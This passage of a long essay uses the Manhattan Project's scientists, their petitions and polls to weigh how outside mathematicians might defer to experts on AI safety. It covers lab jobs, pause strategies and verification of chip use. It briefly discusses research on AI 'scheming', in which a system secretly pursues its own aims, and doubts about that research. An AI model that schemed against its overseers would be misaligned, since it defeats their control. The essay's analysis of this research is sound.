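People in Chicago did stop to think. Byers attributes this to the slower pace of work there, because the laboratory had largely solved its main problems. If that is right, the discussions interrupted little work and delayed the bomb very little. The presence of Franck and Szilard, who were both outspoken, may also have mattered.

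Even the Chicago scientists dated the change later than Rotblat did. Franck and colleagues wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe, in May 1945. But according to the Department of Energy, an intelligence mission called ALSOS had ended Allied fears in 1944. Fear of a German bomb was the scientists' main reason for building their own, and many of them were still working under that fear after people who had read the mission's findings knew it was no longer justified.

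The people in charge, though, had a different reason, and it hadn't lapsed. Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, wrote afterwards that the common objective throughout had been to be the first to produce an atomic weapon "and use it". Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, was defending a decision he had helped to make, but wartime records support him. Byers quotes minutes from May 1943, two years before Germany surrendered, in which a committee discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. In March 1945 Groves noted that he and a senior official agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead". He had also remarked on what backing out would do to the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

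Many of the scientists had made the mistake that Benson-Tilsen describes in *Dangers of deference*. They saw their leaders hurrying to build a bomb and assumed that the leaders shared their reason for building it. The mathematician could make the same mistake about a frontier lab. If she joins because she believes its leaders would stop when a system looked dangerous, she should find out whether they have said so, and what they said would count as dangerous.

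### Dissent after the decision

In the spring of 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientific administrators, to advise President Truman on the bomb. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Franck's committee finished its report ten days later. Its members said they didn't presume to speak with authority on policy, but were among the few citizens who knew of the danger. They feared that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of an international agreement to prevent one. They proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

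They also predicted that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949. Their judgement was excellent on this question, which depended a good deal on physics and engineering. Nobody can say whether they were right that a demonstration would have improved the chances of an agreement.

The committee's scientific advisers, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, gave their opinion on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In the next paragraph they wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems the bomb presented.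 Oppenheimer later said that they "didn't know beans about the military situation".

Their modesty was honest, but they expressed it only after answering the question. They could have reported what they knew as physicists, such as how likely a demonstration was to fail, and left others to judge whether one would persuade the Japanese government to surrender. Instead, four eminent scientists gave officials a recommendation that rested largely on matters they said they had no special ability to judge. Benson-Tilsen's advice to separate one's own contribution would help to prevent this confusion. Burr (2005) records in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* that the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision on 21 June.

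In July, Compton had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, poll the scientists in Chicago. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
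| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly, but don't use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

The first three options allowed for full use at some point, and together they got 87% of the votes. According to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, this became the claim that 87% of the scientists favoured some sort of military use. It is just as accurate to say that 85% rejected the first option, which was closest to what the government was about to do. The most popular answer is also ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" might have meant an attack on a base with people in it. The poll does show that most voters wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb.

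Szilard was meanwhile collecting signatures for a petition to Truman. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out using the bomb in the current phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. Szilard then softened it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard's 69 co-signers ranged from a chief physicist to research assistants and a technician.

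The petition went from Szilard to Compton, then to an officer named Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves didn't send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Truman never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, 20 days after the date on the petition and 66 days after the Interim Committee's recommendation.

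Earlier dissent came in time but also failed, because the people it was meant to persuade wanted something else. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing nuclear technology with other nations, including the Soviet Union, as a step towards international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but that September the two leaders rejected the idea. Szilard tried to see Roosevelt in the spring of 1945 with a letter of support from Einstein, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, and came away thinking that Byrnes wanted the bomb to make the Russians "more manageable".

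The dissenters may have had a small influence. Many scientists wanted the United States to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, and Burr notes that the Interim Committee recommended this in June. Ralph Bard, a committee member, also came to favour a warning to Japan. Historians still disagree about whether the bombing was necessary to end the war, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the scientists' judgement was better than the government's. Szilard didn't expect to succeed. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), sent with an earlier version of the petition, he told colleagues that it mattered for scientists to go on record however small their chance of changing events. He added that, because of the secrecy, only they were in a position to form an opinion.

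### Where AI safety differs

That is much less true of AI. Outsiders can read most of the arguments about its dangers, and a safety researcher who resigns can usually explain why, within the limits of her contract. Rotblat, who left more than five months before the Interim Committee made its recommendation, wasn't free to talk to his colleagues. If he had been, he might have prompted some of them to ask why they were still there. But AI labs also keep some relevant secrets, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence from METR's assessment. An employee may then know that a reason for the work no longer holds while outsiders who rely on it don't, or the other way round.

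AI safety researchers also have a choice of employers. A physicist who wanted to work on an American bomb, but for a different purpose, had nowhere else to go. The mathematician can turn down a frontier lab and work at a university or a non-profit, so she can more easily refuse to work for an institution while still deferring to somebody about which problem to solve. Her refusal might not slow the lab down, though, since Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow Los Alamos.

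The harm a technical contributor could do by deferring depends on where she works. Rotblat was helping to build the weapon. If Benson-Tilsen is right, the decision theorists of 2016 mostly wasted their effort on the wrong thing, but they didn't cause a disaster. A safety researcher whose methods let a lab release dangerous systems sooner would be somewhere between the two.

The biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and AI safety, for the division of labour, is that the bomb had a clear test. A physicist could work on one component for two years without understanding the rest, because somebody would eventually assemble the bomb and see whether it exploded. A safety team that divides its work the same way may have no such test before a lab relies on the result. The Manhattan Project's speed is therefore a better argument for deferring on components that a team can test than for deferring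 on whether the whole plan makes sense.

AI safety is also unlikely to have an event as clear as Germany's surrender, after which people can see that their reason for joining has gone. If the mathematician joins a lab because she thinks it will be more careful than its rivals, that could stop being true gradually, over several releases, with no particular day on which she ought to resign. As with a borrowed forecast, she could write down at the start what would change her mind. Feynman's experience suggests that she may not think to reconsider once the work is going well.

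## Outsiders who think building superintelligence is dangerous

The scientists in Chicago were already building the bomb when they began to discuss what it was for, but many people with similar worries about AI haven't joined anything yet. Suppose the mathematician with the job offer has a colleague, a topologist, who has no friend in AI safety. The topologist has come to believe only that building superintelligence is dangerous. He doesn't know how dangerous it is, when superintelligence will arrive, or what would help, and he doesn't want to become a strategist.

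### What one belief settles

The topologist's belief gives him a reason not to help build superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". If a frontier lab offers him a job making its models better at mathematics, the topologist can apply that standard and turn the job down without knowing anything about research agendas.

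Believing that building superintelligence is dangerous doesn't tell an outsider whether the whole world should stop. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) accepts a moderate existential risk and still argues for building superintelligence now. It argues that never building it would be worse than taking the risk, and that a pause could easily become permanent because current progress depends on huge investments, and investors who lost confidence would be hard to win back. Katja Grace (2026) takes the opposite view in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks a world that stopped would probably start again before very long, and that stopping too little would be a far worse mistake than stopping too much.

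Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let a future with safe superintelligence be worth 1 and extinction 0. Suppose that building it now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that building it after a pause carries a 5% risk. Let *r* be the chance that nobody ever starts again, and *w* the value of the world in that case. Pausing is better if

(1 − *r*) × 0.95 + *r* × *w* > 0.9.

If a world without superintelligence is worth nothing (*w* = 0), pausing is better only if *r* is below about 5%. If it is worth half as much as a world with safe superintelligence, *r* can be as high as 11%. And if the risk is 50% now and 25% after a pause, pausing is better for any *r* up to a third, even if *w* is zero. The topologist's belief that superintelligence is dangerous is consistent with all of these cases.

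It doesn't tell him how urgent the matter is, either. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees that AI poses a risk but sees no realistic way for it to kill everyone in the next three years. (A company called Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promises that this didn't affect its views.)

Someone who agreed with wolajacy might take the job that the topologist turned down, so the topologist's refusal rests on a presumption, which a good argument could overturn. He can wait for that argument, because he can still apply to a lab if it later convinces him, but he can't take back work he has already done for one.

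### What mathematicians are hearing

Mathematicians have more reason than most people to think about this now. The academic mathematician who wrote about colleagues' incredulous stares reports that amateurs are successfully using GPT to prove theorems that would once have made a mathematician's career. Many researchers are struggling with the thought that their life's work no longer matters.

According to the writer, the doom they feel is mostly about losing their jobs, and people can expect AI to take their job without expecting it to kill anyone. People who feel this way are open to joining AI safety, but also to joining a lab. The writer sees many academics considering lab jobs without having heard the basic arguments about extinction, and thinks it would be much easier to persuade a good share of them not to go than to get them to do useful alignment research.

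The evidence for this is modest. The writer has talked to colleagues and students, and about twenty of them now put the chance of catastrophe above 5%. The writer doesn't report whether any of them turned down a job, and suspects that the conversations worked only because these people already trusted the writer. Some of the twenty may be deferring to someone they like. One reader doubted that "don't" is easier to get across than "do", since people find it hard to admit a problem is real when they have no way to work on it. The writer replied that "don't help them build it faster" is very simple, but conceded that mathematicians may not be used to the idea, since working on a problem in mathematics can hardly make it worse.

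Readers made very different suggestions for what mathematicians could do instead. One offered more than a hundred pages of open problems in eight research agendas, which Claude and GPT had generated. Another thought that pointing newcomers at the parts of the problem that matter doesn't work, and that even three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced wouldn't come close to a solution. A third wanted mathematicians to work on raising human intelligence while the world halts AGI research. A fourth suggested voting against AI data centres and persuading one other person to do the same.

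The LessWrong user alkjash, also a mathematician, is more hopeful about finding them technical work. *AI safety: a short FAQ for mathematicians* compares AI safety to the Second World War. The war was everyone's problem, and mathematicians contributed to the bomb, cryptography, ballistics, operations research and game theory. alkjash argues that AI safety can absorb a lot of people because it involves many problems, including getting chosen values into a model, deciding what those values should be, managing a world with several rival AI systems, securing dangerous discoveries, and monitoring chips so that a pause could hold.

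The comparison works in one respect, because a mathematician in 1942 could break codes without having a plan to win the war. But the Allied governments had a plan, and a codebreaker could be fairly sure which side he was helping. The topologist can't be that sure. alkjash mentions, for example, that some researchers want superintelligence to stay subservient, that others want it to support human flourishing even if it isn't subservient, and that many believe only one of these is possible or ethical. The topologist would be taking sides by picking a problem from the list. The bomb is also an awkward example of a contribution, because many of its builders came to regret how it was used.

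alkjash's suggestions for getting started include reading groups, university safety groups, grants and fellowships, and they weakly endorse a fellowship at Anthropic. A reader could therefore follow them into one of the companies that the other advice would keep him out of. alkjash also points out that mathematicians have already helped to steer AI. They built benchmarks such as FrontierMath with frontier labs, and those benchmarks are probably part of the reason why current models are so good at mathematics.

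LessWrong rejected the FAQ because the site's rules exclude text that a language model has written, co-written or edited, and alkjash credits Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT 6 Astra with help. According to the notice, the rejection was automated.

An outsider may also have trouble starting at all. In "Levels of Responsibility", a note on *alkjash's Shortform* (a page of short posts dating from 2020), alkjash describes a psychological block that prevented any contribution to alignment for many years and has only recently lifted. alkjash isn't sure whether others have the same problem, but the FAQ says that mathematicians learn a kind of helplessness about the world outside their subject. It also describes a thought from graduate school, that being a personal assistant to a much more brilliant supervisor would do more for mathematics than proving theorems alone. Someone who thinks this way might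 find it much easier to begin a defined task under a good supervisor than a strategy for the whole problem. Nanda's early career suggests the same, though two people are not much evidence.

### What a closed field lacks

Transformer's article on insularity gives some reasons why AI safety might want the topologist even if he never works on strategy. The field built its own funders, fellowships and websites outside the universities, and many researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners in their own office or at a frontier lab. Much of the field's money comes from funders with ties to effective altruism, especially Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder.

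The article describes two problems this causes. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. A group of critics also worry that researchers read too much into experiments on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compare this work to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which confirmation bias and insularity misled well-meaning scientists. Most papers that report scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon.

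An outsider doesn't share that history. In the earlier example of shared error, a hundred people with the same reading habits counted as only 3.3 independent people. Adding an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises that to 4.3, but only if the field gives his opinion nearly a quarter of the total weight. In a simple average of 101 opinions, he would hardly count. If his errors are typically twice as large as theirs, he adds only 0.25 instead of 1.

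He will probably lose this advantage if he enters the field in the usual way. A fellowship would give him the same reading list and the same friends as everyone else, and after a year he might make the same mistakes. So researchers in the field should ask him to judge their work while he is still new, starting with what he knows. He could check whether a theorem in an alignment paper supports the paper's conclusion, or whether mathematicians in another branch solved the same problem in the 1970s.

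Outsiders have trouble getting into the field. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for Dovetail, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Speed is also a reason to avoid those venues, since even the fastest conferences take about three months, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research. But the topologist could comment on a draft in an afternoon, so the field can benefit from outsiders without bringing back slow peer review.

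### The same job, two opposite recommendations

If the topologist decides to help, he needs to know how. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit. Less than seven weeks later, *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) urged people like them to apply.

This stems from a dispute over prosaic alignment, meaning alignment research on today's kinds of model. Critics think its methods probably won't work on superintelligence. They argue that because a lab has to align a model to some degree before selling it, the research gets products out sooner without making superintelligence any safer. They add that it may also prevent a warning shot, an accident alarming enough to make the world pause. Defenders think the field is learning things that may well carry over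 to superintelligence. At the very least, they say, the research will let people safely use systems one or two generations more advanced than they otherwise could, and those systems can then help with alignment.

Halberstadt thinks this dispute should matter to an independent researcher who is choosing a topic, but shouldn't put anyone off a job at a lab. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If a worried person stays away, somebody equally good who doesn't care about extinction will take the job, and the lab will go just as fast.

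If that is true, though, the topologist would do no more good than harm by taking the job. A commenter made roughly this objection, arguing that if somebody else would do the work just as well, worried people are free to go where nobody would replace them. The commenter also doubted that lab staff are so easy to replace, since labs sometimes fail to fill alignment roles or settle for weaker candidates. In that case the topologist would make more difference by joining, but if the critics of prosaic alignment are right, part of that difference would be to speed up the lab.

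Halberstadt replied that the replacement would do different work. Someone who doesn't care about extinction will help release the current model, while someone who does can push for research that might apply to superintelligence. This is a good reason for a person with strategic judgement to join, but a much weaker one for a technical contributor who lets the manager choose the problem, because he would do the same work as his replacement. The commenter's impression is that most people on these teams don't speak up forcefully, though a few do and have a huge impact.

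Halberstadt also admits that the same argument seems to justify working on capabilities, but gives no clear answer beyond saying that capabilities research is obviously bad and prosaic alignment is a borderline case.

Halberstadt's advice is for people who would otherwise do nothing for AI safety. Halberstadt's alternative is an ordinary software job, and Halberstadt thinks anyone who could do theoretical alignment work outside the labs should do that instead. The topologist probably could, so Halberstadt and Bengio disagree much less about what he should do than the titles of their pieces suggest.

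### Stopping alone or preparing for a race

A wider argument had begun in October, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander uses the term for the view that companies worried about alignment must stop even if their rivals carry on. On this view, worried employees must also quit, even if they do safety work and think their company is better than the others, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries keep racing.

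Alexander contrasts Plan A, a global pause, with Plan C, which covers everything people might do without one. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, Plan A would be best but probably won't happen, so people should support it while preparing for Plan C. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to verify that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs AI companies full of people who take alignment seriously. If all of those people quit in protest, they may slightly raise the chance of a pause but ruin the chances of surviving without one.

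Whether that is a bad trade depends on how likely people are to survive without a pause. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and the chance of survival is 90% with one and 50% without. Raising the chance of a pause by one percentage point then adds about 0.4 points to the overall chance of survival, while lowering the 50% by one point subtracts 0.9. So a campaign that makes a pause one point likelier is worth running if it lowers the chance of survival under Plan C by less than about 0.44 points. That limit rises to 0.89 points if the chance of survival without a pause is only 10%, and falls to 0.11 if it is 80%. Two people could therefore agree about all the effects of mass resignations and still disagree about whether to call for them, because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

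Mowshowitz doubts that there is much of a trade-off between the plans, because most actions that help one also help the other. Reasonable versions of stopping and speaking out would probably help even Plan C, though Mowshowitz is unsure. Mowshowitz agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but not that every person or group has to. In Kitcher's model, too, a community can cover two agendas while each member works on one.

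Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He describes it as a race in which the companies that care about alignment build the largest lead they can, pause at the critical point to make one AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. He thinks this is equivalent to openly nationalist calls to win the race, because the argument in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it first. He prefers a principle from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Several companies could each think they were the good ones, and then all of them would race.

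*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment, and he accepts that they might fail to arrange one.

Others question what it would mean for one company to pause alone. Decker sides with Alexander because weaker companies would catch up with a leader that paused, and would then take more risks. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) answers that a company could stop training new models, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. He thinks Alexander mostly argues against a cruder kind of pause. He also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others join, because they would have to act on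 ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies tend not to do.

The topologist can't settle this by counting famous names. Bengio knows a great deal about neural networks, but whether resignations lead to a pause is a political question, and the people who run safety teams inside the labs have evidently reached a different conclusion. The topologist might learn more from *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026). Herd and cousin_it began on opposite sides, exchanged statements in private and revised them until neither wanted to change anything more. They convinced each other on many points. They could still be wrong, but the topologist can see which arguments they kept after hearing a serious reply.

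### Three things he could do

He could join a lab's safety team. He would then rely on his research lead's judgement that the team's methods will still work on much stronger systems, and on the company leaders' judgement that the world is better off with their company in the race. He should at least know what those leaders are planning. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on one decisive act. CA23 grants that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which wouldn't leave much time for the alignment research.

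CA23 is a critic, and Anthropic might describe its plan quite differently. But if the leaders are wrong, the topologist will have helped bring the danger closer, and he may be slow to notice because his colleagues and salary depend on the same judgement. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, tells Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on politics, and alleges that the company has lobbied against regulation that its staff might want. Employees can check some of this for themselves. Halberstadt advises recruits to announce their red lines before they start, so that friends can hold them to it. The topologist might say, for example, that he will resign if the lab trains a model that its own safety team says it can't monitor. He would need to decide this before he had a team he liked.

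He could do technical work somewhere else. He would then mostly rely on a mentor or funder to judge whether a problem is worth solving and whether there is time to solve it. If they are wrong, he wastes some years. He might also do harm, because a lab can use a published method whether or not its author works there, so the dispute over prosaic alignment would still apply to his work. Theory is further from any product. alkjash describes toy models in which programs that can read each other's code reliably cooperate, even in a game where each would gain by betraying the other. Questions about stable minds that can modify themselves may reduce to fixed-point problems, which a topologist would recognise. But a reader of the post about mathematicians' doom thinks many problems of this kind are too vague or too hard to make progress on.

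Working outside the labs wouldn't make him fully independent of them either. alkjash cites a projection that funding for safety research will grow about tenfold when certain labs go public. Some of his salary might then come from people who got rich from a lab's success.

Or he could decline to work on AI and say publicly why. Declining requires almost no reliance on other people's judgment, since it follows from what he already believes. Speaking publicly requires more. If he calls for a halt, he relies on people like Grace, who thinks that involving the public isn't very dangerous. If he urges lab staff to resign, he relies on people like Bengio. If they are wrong and Alexander is right, the topologist will have helped to drive careful people out of the companies where they are most needed. One topologist probably won't have much effect either way, and Halberstadt thinks a resignation has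 far more influence than saying "I could have worked at Anthropic". A leading mathematician who publicly refused a real offer might have more influence, particularly on other mathematicians.

Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. That trust could help the topologist, but he would be using a reputation earned in topology to speak about AI, much as Oppenheimer's panel used theirs to advise on a demonstration. He can avoid misleading people by saying which views he reached himself and naming whoever he follows on the rest.

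### Work that rival strategies share

He may not have to choose between the experts yet. Suppose a job on a lab's alignment team is worth 8 if such work reduces the risk and −6 if it mainly speeds up the lab, while some other project is worth 3 either way. He should take the lab job only if he is more than 64% sure that the work reduces the risk. If he has read both sides and is still only about 50% sure, the other project is clearly better.

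Verification looks like a project of this kind. A global pause and a pause among a few companies both need a way to check that nobody in the agreement is secretly training a new model. Irving's version would be easier to run if a company could tell whether its rivals had stopped. People who disagree about SURA could therefore use the same tools, though wolajacy, who doesn't want a pause, would presumably find them less useful.

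Some of the work is mathematical. Suppose inspectors have a complete list of the world's advanced chips, and a developer secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. If the inspectors check 300 chips at random, they will find at least one of those chips with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The probability is nearly the same whether the list contains a hundred thousand chips or ten million. In practice the list won't be complete, and an inspector may not be able to tell a training run from ordinary use. Those problems are harder, and a technical contributor could work on them without deciding whether Alexander or Buterin is right.

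Several strategies also need outside groups to test AI models. Campaigners for a pause can show the results to politicians, and a company that intends to pause at the critical point has to know when it has reached it. Halberstadt's commenter thinks the teams at METR and Encode, an advocacy group, probably reduce the risk more per person than the alignment teams at most labs. The commenter adds that both are short of talented people and can probably use only those who care about extinction, so the topologist would be harder to replace there. He would have to be careful about what he built, because labs can train towards a test meant to warn of a dangerous ability, as they may have done with the mathematics benchmarks.

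Checking safety research is useful to almost everyone. If a paper wrongly reports that a model schemes, people who want a pause will lose credibility when somebody refutes it. If a paper wrongly reports that a method prevents scheming, a lab may rely on it.

The topologist could also ask colleagues who have offers from labs to spend an afternoon on the arguments about extinction before they accept. The academic mathematician who worries about the exodus would like some of these colleagues to decline. Halberstadt would rather see lab safety jobs go to people who take the risk seriously, and Plan C depends on companies that employ many such people. The mathematician, Halberstadt and supporters of Plan C would all be glad if he had that conversation, though they hope for different answers. He needs to be able to explain one threat model to have it, but he doesn't need a strategy.
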